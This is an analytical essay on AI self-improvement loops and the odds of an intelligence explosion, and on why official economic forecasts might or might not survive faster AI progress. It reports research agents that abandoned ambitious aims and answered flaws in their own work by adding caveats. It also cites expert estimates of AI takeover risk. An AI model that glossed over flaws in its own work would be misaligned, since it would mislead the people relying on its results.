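The dates are close together, but most of the methods behind them rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff report, so an error in that evidence would move several dates at once. Davidson's model isn't evidence for an explosion because it assumes one.

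The February date deserves particular caution. Lifland and colleagues got it by keeping only the runs of their model that matched an acceleration to which the model had given a very low probability. If the acceleration has a cause that the model leaves out, these runs could match today's pace and still be wrong about next year. When they also required the runs to show only a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the forecast moved later. They looked for what had gone wrong with the model but couldn't reach strong conclusions.

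The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also takes the possibility of superintelligence in 2027 seriously, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) that year at somewhat under 50%. Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI handles much shorter tasks in OpenAI's real research than such forecasts imply.

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made chatbots practical, and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks for himself. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He puts the risk at about 50% if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can, but hopes the actual risk is much lower because they won't do so.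 He also says that no quantitative model supports any such number, so any estimate is only an opinion.

Christiano's coin-flip odds of a takeover aren't his odds of an intelligence explosion, because a takeover requires both very capable AI and a failure to control it. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) discusses an interview in which he comes closer to estimating the odds of an explosion. He sees a "reasonable chance" that within a year companies will produce AI much better than people at almost everything. Patel summarizes Christiano's view as a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, there will be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

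Like Patel, Christiano argues from mathematics, where he thinks AI brought more progress in October 2026 than the previous decade had. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he said machine learning is "messier" than mathematics and depends more on scarce compute, but also attracts far more attention and money. He doesn't think the present pace can last indefinitely, but he sees no evidence that it will slow in the next four years.

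The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark gave a roughly 60% chance that AI would build its successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. His forecast is about autonomy rather than pace. More than 20 researchers, including Clark, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, took a more cautious view in a paper dated 28 September 2026. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper describes some tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

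Agreement among these people is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them know one another, read one another's work and cite the same METR report, most of whose best evidence is secret. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the idea of AI overthrowing a government by May 2027 an outlier even in this circle, where most people think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance of an explosion before 2029 that makes AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil gives about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Neither thought the gap very large, and both thought that even a 20% chance justified a serious plan.

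### Judgement that is hard to check

A computer can check a formal proof more easily than a hunch that a line of research deserves the next six months of work. If AI learns quickly only where its work can be scored, it might become very good at running experiments but remain mediocre at choosing them.

Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a direct test in which researchers gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and six days. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions, but soon dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half the API budget unspent. When their own reviews found problems, they mostly added caveats. Two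 papers make a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the results and may have preferred their own approach. Still, agents that respond to flaws in their work by adding caveats are some way from replacing researchers.

Agents do much better when someone has defined success for them. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and scored them on how much of a performance gap they closed. Two human researchers had closed 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

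Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests that AI's 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks.

Anthropic replies that AI research rarely depends on brilliant judgement. Ideas like the transformer come years apart, and between them researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. It adds that judgement might be another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. The agents' failure at open-ended research is evidence of what they could do in August 2026, and a system that improves every few months could soon make that result obsolete.

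Patel replies that AI research has plenty of good scores. The standard one in pretraining is how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Researchers could also measure how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. One critic, Cindy Wu, thinks this leaves out most of the work of building general AI, which is turning a vague aim into a measure that a model can't game and finding the data to train for it.

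Patel points to a study he funded of public training sets and architectures from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did. But most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and synthetic text generation, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in any other subject. If so, AI that automates their work would work on data, the larger source of progress, as well as on algorithms. The study covers only pretraining, though. Wu's objection is stronger for reinforcement learning, which needs tasks with reliable graders.

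Another problem with the scores is that small experiments don't always predict what will work at full size. A laboratory can run thousands of small experiments, but only a few full training runs a year, so AI can get thousands of rounds of practice only on the small ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, so a researcher, human or AI, who judged it only on small models would have underrated it.

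### Waiting for experiments

Amdahl's law applies to experiments too. If a project needs two days of thinking and coding and then three days to run an experiment, faster thinking cannot cut the total below three days. Running more experiments at once takes more chips.

The usual reply is that good researchers get more out of the same experiments. While one runs, a fast AI can do a month's worth of thinking about what to try next. It can also look for bugs before a run starts and stop a run as soon as the results look hopeless. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement today, and better choices raise that to one in five, progress doubles even though each experiment takes as long as before. According to a passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten, preserved in Scene Wiki's *ai 2027*, the *AI 2027* forecasters similarly thought that intelligence could speed up research in many small ways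 even with compute held constant.

But choosing better experiments takes the kind of judgement that is hardest for AI to learn. An AI that writes flawless code but lacks this judgement would use the three days to prepare more badly chosen experiments.

Better algorithms can also reduce the computation each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can train a test model of the same capability with half the computation, so it can run twice as many tests on the same chips. Researchers lose some of this advantage if they have to test larger models to learn anything useful about the most advanced ones.

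Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much experiments might delay progress. She starts from METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled. Part of that progress comes from bigger training runs, which AI researchers don't speed up, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If experiments and labour matter about equally, the labour speed-up must be the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about ten, which she compares to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

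On these figures, working ten times as fast only doubles the pace of progress, because compute is limited and new ideas get harder to find. Even so, Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" reaches superintelligence within a year.

The estimate answers the objection less well than it first appears to. Cotra, like Davidson and Houlden, assumes that extra labour always helps a little, so her formula can't show whether faster thinking eventually stops helping. The staff's own figure provides some independent support, but people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Anthropic thought the fourfold gain its researchers reported in March 2026 was somewhat too high. Even if a tenfold speed-up has doubled the pace, the next tenfold could add much less, because by then researchers would be spending nearly all their time waiting for results.

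## The case that the loop is real but too weak to run away

AI can speed up its own development without causing an intelligence explosion. Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that this is roughly what is happening. He estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone run away.

Part of his evidence is that AI could do little research unaided. OpenAI had published how often its models finished real internal research tasks without help, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. The models succeeded on 86% of tasks under 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average.

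Time horizons on benchmarks are much longer. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could do 80% of coding tasks that take a person three hours. Naam extrapolates to about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five extra ECI points double METR's time horizon. His estimate is 16 times the horizon in OpenAI's own research. He grants that the two sets of tasks are different, but doesn't think that explains such a large gap.

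This premise is already dated. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that AI's unaided success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. AI still fails at most of these tasks, but an average over January to July now understates what it can do.

Naam also compares OpenAI researchers' use of AI with their output. Tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose 1.6-fold. If the extra tokens caused all of the increase, each tenfold rise in AI use led to about 25% more experiments. However, experiments need chips as well as ideas, so the count might have risen slowly however good the AI was. The count also wouldn't reflect any improvement in which experiments people chose to run.

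Finally, Naam argues that training and "thinking time" (the computation a model spends on an answer) have steeply diminishing returns, so a laboratory needs ever more resources to keep up the same pace. Anthropic reports that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining its pace, which suggests to Naam that some of AI's help goes into preventing a slowdown.

### Speeding up part of the work

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI can do 60 hours of that work ten times faster. Those 60 hours shrink to six and the other 40 don't change, so the project takes 46 hours, making it about 2.2 times faster overall. If the AI then becomes ten times faster again, the project still takes 40.6 hours, only 12% less.

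The usual reply is that AI will take over the remaining tasks. Eth and Davidson expect that future systems may handle the entire development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing the finished model. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole project goes 3.6 times faster. The speedup rises to 5.3 times at 90% and ten times at 100%. Automating the last tenth nearly doubles the speed, so measurements taken while AI does only part of the research could badly underestimate later speedups.

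I think this is a good reply to anyone who treats today's loop as a permanent limit.

But it doesn't show how long the remaining tasks will take to automate, and they are probably last because they are hardest. Some of AI's improvements also fail to reach the next round of research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole process of evaluating, training and deploying a successor, and allows for some of the potential gain being lost along the way. The essay *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that the losses will grow as laboratories add agents and compute, because more of the work will be repetition.

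AI agents may also run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but reaches only the low-hanging ones. Karpathy's agent found savings in code that one person had tuned for a few months. METR used a harder test, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In that contest, 82 successive improvements had already produced a 33-fold speed-up, and by METR's very uncertain estimate, each further 1% took people about 16 hours of work. The Decoder reports that METR gave six AI models the optimised code and up to $10,000 each, and that agents have made only small contributions so far.

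### How strong the loop would have to be

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating even if laboratories added no more people or chips. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and describe several channels that could contribute to it.

In the core loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Each algorithmic discovery can also make the next one easier or harder to find. In other loops, better AI brings in revenue, which a company can spend on training compute and data, or on chips for experiments and for running more AI researchers.

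Their rough calculation leaves out the money channels, which they expect to be slower. For the rest, the condition is:

return to research × research gained per ECI point × ECI points gained from efficiency > 1

The return to research is the r of the earlier equations. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because training efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and experiment compute. They use 6.5 for the last term, based on the historical relationship between ECI scores and training compute. At that value, doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling efficiency does the same. The loop therefore sustains itself if each ECI point adds at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

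To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not shown that AI clearly sped up engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point.

With these numbers, a doubling of training efficiency raises the ECI by 4.5 points, which raises research effort by about 48%. But when r is 1, research effort has to double for the next doubling of efficiency to arrive as quickly as the last. A 48% increase is too small, so progress slows unless the laboratory adds people or chips.

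Multiplying the three terms gives the loop a strength of 0.56. It would need a strength of 1, about 1.8 times as much, to sustain itself. On the same scale, Naam's estimate would be between 0.1 and 0.2. The table shows how changing one input affects the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues.

| Changed input | Research gained per ECI point | Gain needed | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
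| None | 8.7% | 15.4% | 0.56 |
| AI doubles research effort instead of quadrupling it | 4.3% | 15.4% | 0.28 |
| AI raises research effort 1.4-fold | 2.1% | 15.4% | 0.14 |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold | 8.7% | 18.4% | 0.47 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 8.7% | 7.3% | 1.18 |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points | 17.3% | 15.4% | 1.13 |

The result depends heavily on how much AI adds to research. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated their own gain at 1.4-fold to twofold. With those figures, the loop is roughly four to seven times too weak to run away, which overlaps with Naam's range. Even if the fourfold figure is right for staff, research effort would rise by less because it also depends on compute. If labour and compute matter equally, staff who work four times as fast only double research effort.

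The growth of training efficiency matters just as much, and Epoch AI thinks tenfold a year is possible. Changing that figure alone makes the loop sustain itself rather than fade. But research effort may also have grown more than threefold a year recently, which would lower the return to research again. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

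Another way to estimate AI's contribution is to work out how many extra copies of a model would be as useful as a smarter one. Cunningham and colleagues derive from older research that a gain of one ECI point equals having about 15% to 30% more copies. If laboratories divide their budgets sensibly, the benefit to research is that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI. No laboratory publishes this share. If it were a tenth, each point would add 1.5% to 3% to research, and the loop would be about five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, the same gap that Naam estimates. Laboratories would have to spend about half their research budgets on running AI to close that gap if a point equals 30% more copies, and even the whole budget would fall just short if it equals 15%.

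That share is rising, which is one reason to expect the loop to get stronger. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but appears to be strengthening, and they don't rule out that it could cross the threshold soon. Their 9% is an average over a period that began with almost no measurable help from AI, so the latest models probably added more per point than the early ones. If all of the gain came in the second half of the period, the loop would already be above the threshold, as the last row of the table shows.

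The loop could also run away if revenue buys enough chips and data. In a fuller version of the model, the strengths of the channels add up, so a core loop of 0.56 would need another 0.44 from this spending to reach the threshold of 1. Garicano and Imas are less optimistic about spending. They find that each unit of AI progress has been getting more expensive, as Noah Smith recounts in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*

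A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a good deal. Suppose people and chips alone would improve efficiency by 10%. With a loop of strength 0.2, the AI adds 2% in the next round, then 0.4%, and so on, for a total of 12.5%. With a strength of 0.56, the total is about 23%, more than twice the improvement without the loop. An economic forecast that ignored the loop could therefore be badly wrong about dates even if Naam's sceptical conclusion is correct.

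METR's later report on Anthropic counts against one of Naam's arguments, that the pace of AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, mostly because of AI, whereas a loop of the strength Naam estimates should add no more than about 25%. If METR is right, the loop at Anthropic is considerably stronger than he thought, at least for now.

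AI's acceleration of its own development might not last. Training a model involves many processes, and Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve some much more than others. If a low-level program already runs at 50% of its maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. Progress could then come in a "growth spurt" that ends when AI has made the improvements it is good at finding. The acceleration could also be confined to work that computers can check, such as mathematics and code, with little effect on the abilities that most businesses would pay for.

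In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They discuss several ways an acceleration could die out but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Why a million agents may not help much

If AI researchers are software, a laboratory can make up for their weaknesses by running more of them. OpenAI used around 10,000 agents at a time in the run that it says solved a Millennium Prize problem. Naam replies in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that this number doesn't measure how much the additional agents contributed.

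Models of an intelligence explosion often assume that additional researchers contribute a lot. In Eth and Davidson's toy example, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Naam also cites a 2026 paper in which Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. In the experiments he reviews, adding agents often speeds up problem-solving, but the gains in the ability to solve harder problems shrink very quickly and sometimes stop. The clearest evidence from larger teams suggests logarithmic returns or worse.

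With logarithmic returns, each doubling of the number of agents adds the same amount to their output. Suppose a laboratory's agents produce 10 units of research a month and need 10 units to double the efficiency of their software, so the first doubling takes one month. The same chips can then run twice as many agents, but this raises output only to 11 units a month. If each doubling requires 20% more research than the last, the second requires 12 units and takes just under 1.1 months. After ten doublings, the laboratory has about a thousand times as many agents as it started with, but the next doubling takes about three months. After 20, it has about a million times as many, and the next doubling takes over a year.

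Diminishing returns don't always have this effect. If doubling the agents raised output by 41%, each doubling of efficiency would take about 15% less time than the one before, and progress would accelerate. The outcome depends on whether each doubling of the agents adds a fixed percentage or a fixed amount to output. CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, made a similar point in an older blog post, using chess as an example of diminishing returns. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it rises only slightly faster than a straight line.

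Naam's evidence is mostly about groups of today's models working on the same hard problem. AI research is easier to divide, because a laboratory has many separate bugs to fix and ideas to test, and he accepts that returns to adding agents can be close to linear when jobs are independent. His argument also applies only to the number of agents, but a laboratory that improves its software can run smarter agents as well as more of them. He acknowledges that the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" imagined by Dario Amodei depends on how intelligent each agent is. He expects self-improvement will need conceptual breakthroughs to become self-sustaining, and doubts that large numbers of today's agents would make them.

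Extra agents also have to wait for new models to finish training. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord calls the time it takes to go once round the loop the "generation time". He shows that AI capability can head towards infinity at a fixed date, as it does in some of the simpler equations, only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. But growth can be faster than exponential even if the generation time stays constant. For example, if each generation takes three months, and capability doubles in the first, triples in the second, quadruples in the third and so on, it never becomes infinite but rises more than 360,000-fold in two years.

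## The case that economic forecasts would survive faster AI progress

Few economic forecasters take a side on whether AI will set off runaway progress in AI research. Many think the answer matters less than it seems to, because output also depends on tasks that AI can't do, and firms take years to reorganise around the ones it can. Some official forecasts are safe instead because they include only a very small effect from AI.

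### What the forecasts assume

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the US Congress's non-partisan forecaster, expects inflation-adjusted economic growth to average 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036 (*The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides*, 2026). AI contributes 0.1 percentage points a year through total factor productivity, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (*Ученые из США предупредили о фискальных рисках развития ИИ*, 2026). That would make the economy 1% larger in 2036 than it would be without AI, according to Bove (*Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*, 2026).

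At CBO's rate, the economy grows 1% in about seven months. If self-improving AI delivered the whole 1% gain in 2027 instead of spreading it over the decade, CBO's forecast would be about 0.9% too low that year and correct again by 2036.

Even a much larger error about AI would be hard to detect. CBO thinks there is roughly a two-thirds chance that growth before adjusting for inflation will average between 2.7% and 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. If AI contributed ten times as much as CBO assumes, growth would be 0.9 points a year higher. Starting from the middle of CBO's range, and with inflation unchanged, growth would still fall within it. The economy would end up about 9% larger than forecast, but that wouldn't show that the forecast had failed. The Trump administration's forecast for growth after inflation, 3.0% a year according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget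 Office's Updated Projections*, already differs from CBO's by more than 0.9 points.

The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) October 2026 forecast looked only two years ahead, and AI mattered to it mainly as a source of investment. The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026) reports that spending on AI infrastructure largely explained a slight improvement in the outlook. The IMF also assumed that the boom in AI demand would moderate, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). A stronger self-improvement loop could quickly upset that assumption, because a laboratory that gets good research from its chips has a strong reason to buy more. Spending could therefore make a forecast wrong years before any gain in productivity does.

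The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, expects more from AI but gives a wide range. In *G7 France*, a publication for the Évian summit, it estimates that AI will add 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the G7 economies over the next decade, depending on how quickly firms adopt it. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) reports a range of 0.3 to 0.7 points for total factor productivity in the United States. According to Capital Brief's *The OECD is 'essentially agnostic' on the impact of AI*, the OECD has also left AI out of a productivity outlook because it wasn't sure that AI would help.

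Among academic economists, Daron Acemoglu of MIT produced the best-known low estimate in 2024, that AI would add about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth for a decade. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford look much further ahead in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), which reports preliminary results. Coey (2026), a critic, summarises these in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* as output 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might be detectable some time after 2100. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth rises to 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026).

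| Forecast | Period | Figure | Assumption about AI | Does AI speed up its own development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, United States | 2027–2036 | Growth of 1.8% a year, with 0.1 points from AI | Adoption widens and adds a small fixed amount | No |
| IMF, from The Korea Times | 2026–2027 | World growth of 3.1%, then 3.4%; US growth of 2.3% in both years | The boom in AI demand moderates | No |
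| OECD, from *G7 France* | Next decade | 0.2 to 1.3 points a year of labour productivity growth | The gain depends on the pace of adoption | No |
| Filippucci and colleagues, United States | Next decade | 0.3 to 0.7 points a year of total factor productivity growth | A range drawn from OECD work and related studies | No |
| Acemoglu, United States | Decade from 2024 | About 0.1 points a year | Tasks affected and savings fixed in advance | No |
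| Jones and Tonetti, United States | To 2040 and beyond | Output 4% higher by 2040; growth of 13% a year by then in the fastest scenario | Automation spreads from task to task, at different speeds in different scenarios | Partly, because machines also take over research tasks |

None of the official forecasts includes the loop in which AI helps improve AI. Jones and Tonetti come closest to including it, since automation in their model speeds up the discovery of new ideas as well as the production of goods.

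Official economists know about the loop. In one paragraph of *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a note by IMF staff, Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) say that AI-driven research could lead to either bounded or explosive growth. But the IMF hasn't put a number on that possibility in its forecast.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

Acemoglu's estimate has the same form as the earlier hypothetical forecast of a 2.5% gain. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects, the share of those that firms will find it profitable to automate within ten years, and the average saving on each. With round numbers close to his, the gain over the decade is

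20% × 25% × 15% = 0.75%

or a little under 0.1 points a year.

If a firm saves 15% on a task that makes up 1% of its costs, its total costs fall by 0.15%, and the same resources can produce about 0.15% more. Adding up these savings across the economy gives the overall gain. Each task is weighted by its share of costs so that a saving on expensive work counts for more than the same percentage saving on trivial work.

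A faster loop would most directly raise the first number, because more capable AI can do more tasks. It would raise the other numbers if it made AI cheaper and more reliable, but they also depend on things outside the laboratory, such as the cost to a hospital of rebuilding its records system. The next table triples each number in turn.

| Change | Tasks affected | Profitable to automate | Saving | Cost reduction over ten years |
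|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 25% | 15% | 0.75% |
| AI can do more tasks | 60% | 25% | 15% | 2.25% |
| Automation pays more often | 20% | 75% | 15% | 2.25% |
| AI saves more on each task | 20% | 25% | 45% | 2.25% |
| All of these | 60% | 75% | 45% | 20.25% |

An economist can accept that AI is improving much faster than expected and barely change the forecast, because tripling one of the three numbers still leaves the gain small. Tripling all three makes the gain 27 times as big. With costs 20% lower, the same resources would produce about 25% more, or roughly 2.3% more each year for a decade. Adding that to CBO's growth rate would more than double it.

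So the low estimate comes from modest inputs, and economists who chose other inputs or models got higher estimates. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, a brief on OECD research that builds on Acemoglu's work, gives a range of predictions from his 0.1 points a year to about one point. The inputs also go out of date, because a saving measured on early chatbots is a poor guide to what firms will save with agents that can work for hours.

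Barhoumi and colleagues point out that AI can raise growth by automating tasks, by making people more productive within their tasks, and by speeding up research and development. Acemoglu's multiplication covers only the first two. If AI also helps people discover drugs and materials faster, the economy gets new gains every year. Acemoglu's calculation produces one gain for one decade, so it could never have shown accelerating growth, whatever numbers went into it.

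### Weak links

Jones's argument is harder to answer with better AI, because it works even if AI becomes infinitely good at some tasks.

A firm has many tasks, such as finding suppliers, checking quality and delivering on time. If it fails at one, doing the others brilliantly doesn't help much. Similarly, the failure of a rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, however well its other parts worked. A weak link is a task that limits the overall result in this way.

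Suppose that every unit of output requires a fixed amount of each task. AI makes some of the tasks, which account for a share s of all costs, A times as productive, and leaves the others as they were. The resources needed to produce one unit then fall from 1 to

s/A + (1 − s)

and the output from the same resources is multiplied by

1 / (s/A + 1 − s)

This is the harmonic mean of the tasks' productivities, a kind of average in which the slowest tasks count most. As A grows without limit, s/A shrinks to nothing and the multiplier approaches

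1 / (1 − s)

It is Amdahl's law again, applied to the economy instead of a research project.

Software makes up about 2% of US output. If it became infinitely productive, total output would rise by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. If AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, output would double, but most of that gain would come early. Output would reach 1.82 times its original level once those tasks were ten times as productive, and 1.98 times once they were 100 times as productive. Going from there to infinite productivity would add only another 1%. An intelligence explosion that made AI vastly better at what it already did well would therefore barely raise economic output.

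However, the harmonic mean assumes that firms can't substitute one task for another. With a geometric mean, which allows more substitution, a single infinitely productive task would make output infinite. Real firms probably fall somewhere in between. For example, a manufacturer with unlimited free design work could redesign its products to need less assembly, and gain more than the harmonic mean predicts. Barhoumi and colleagues take the usual view among growth economists that substitution is limited, so even very high productivity in automated tasks may add only modestly to growth.

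Jones and Tonetti look for evidence of weak links in history. They find that, within individual tasks in the US economy, the productivity of capital has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than the productivity of labour. At that rate, a machine's advantage over a worker doubles about every 23 years. They argue that automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines, and that it explains around half of past growth (Markus' Academy, *Past Automation and Future AI*, 2026). Yet decades of such improvement didn't lead to explosive growth. This is good evidence that weak links have held growth down, although no earlier machine could take over new kinds of mental work as quickly as AI does.

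Research has weak links as well. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will accelerate only when machines can do the vast majority of the tasks that hold it back, so the largest gains come late.

### Adoption at the speed of organisations

In Jones's argument, s is the share of tasks that AI actually does, which may be much smaller than the share it could do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind Normal Tech, argue that this gap closes only as fast as organisations can change. A laboratory can invent a better model in months, but other companies then have to build useful products with it, and their customers have to change how they work. Electricity followed this pattern. Factory owners gained little from replacing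 a steam engine with an electric motor, and the big gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their factories around many small motors.

Prices suggest that access isn't the main obstacle to adoption. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the cost of using certain frontier models has fallen by more than 99%. Experts at the IMF workshop they describe thought that uncertain regulation, the burden of compliance, organisational inertia and distrust of AI's reliability held firms back more than access did. Self-improvement in a laboratory wouldn't remove most of these obstacles, though more reliable AI would help with the distrust. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that most US firms use AI very little or not at all.

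Slow adoption could keep faster AI progress from changing an economic forecast. Suppose a forecaster expects the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do to grow by six percentage points a year, reaching 60% in ten years. Then suppose self-improvement lets AI reach 60% in two years instead. If firms can hand over only three points a year, AI will be doing 30% of tasks after ten years with or without self-improvement, and the output forecast doesn't change. If firms could hand over 12 points a year, AI would be doing 60% of tasks after five years with self-improvement and 30% without it. By the weak-link formula, output would then be 2.5 times its original level instead of 1.4 times.

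The IMF workshop took a similar approach without the calculations. Around 50 participants considered two futures, and in both AI can do a wide range of mental and manual tasks by the early 2030s. In one future, regulation, public resistance, poor infrastructure and a lack of skills slow adoption, while in the other AI spreads rapidly. The participants expected AI to raise output in both, but by less where adoption was slow. The exercise is useful because it separates what AI can do from what firms do with it. It is weak evidence about which future is more likely, since the organisers chose the speed of adoption in each.

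More capable AI may also be easier to adopt. A firm needs to reorganise a great deal to get value from a tool that handles only parts of jobs, but it would need to reorganise much less for a "drop-in worker", an AI that can take over a job as a new employee would. New firms could use AI from the start and take business from firms that are slow to change.

Even within a single industry, adoption may not be gradual. Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion that a technology usually has little effect until it becomes useful enough to pay for itself, and then raises productivity very quickly in that use before the gains run out. He cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines. If AI crosses these thresholds in one industry after another, national growth could stay fairly smooth. If self-improvement pushed AI past many of them in the same few years, the gains would coincide, and a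 forecast based on the average pace of past technologies would miss them.

Investors seem to expect something closer to the economists' view. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so the prospect of explosive growth should raise interest rates before the growth arrives. Barhoumi and colleagues see limited evidence of this in current inflation-adjusted rates. But investors could be wrong about AI too, and many of them read the economists' forecasts.

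### How quickly AI could take over more tasks

The weak-link formula limits how much richer the economy can get while some tasks remain out of AI's reach, but not how quickly it gets there. If AI became vastly productive at half of all tasks, output would double. Spread over 50 years, that would add about 1.4% a year to growth. Over ten years, it would add 7.2% a year, and CBO's forecast of 1.8% would be far too low.

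A loop in AI research could cause that faster change by making AI capable of more tasks, as well as better at the ones it already does. This also limits the software example, because the 2% is what the economy spends on software today. An AI that does an accountant's or an engineer's work takes over tasks that currently count as labour, so s could grow far beyond 2%.

In reply to Jones, the blog Bayesian Investor accepts much of his argument but expects automation to come earlier, and therefore predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The weak-link formula allows a rough comparison of their views. Suppose that each year AI becomes vastly productive at a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks, and that nothing else raises output. If the fraction is 2%, output grows by about 2% a year indefinitely. Growth of 13%, as in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, requires AI to take over 11.5%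 of the remaining tasks each year, and growth of 30% requires 23%. On these assumptions, Bayesian Investor's forecast requires automation twice as fast as that scenario does, and both growth rates are far from the official forecasts.

Growth would accelerate if AI instead took over the same number of tasks every year, because each year's tasks would be a larger fraction of those left. If AI takes over 5% of all tasks each year, output grows by 5% in the first year, 11% in the year after AI reaches half of all tasks, and 33% in the year after it reaches 80%. After several years of fairly ordinary growth, a forecaster could wrongly conclude that weak links would always keep growth ordinary.

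The pattern depends on AI taking over the last tasks as easily as the first, but many of the last tasks will be physical. Participants at the IMF workshop discussed a model by Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu that divides the economy into an "intelligence" sector, where people can do the work remotely, and a "physical" sector, where someone has to be present. In the model, people move to the physical sector as AI replaces them in the intelligence sector. Even if AI improves rapidly, growth in output may level off once physical work becomes the bottleneck. Better software could help design robots, but someone would still have to build and install them.

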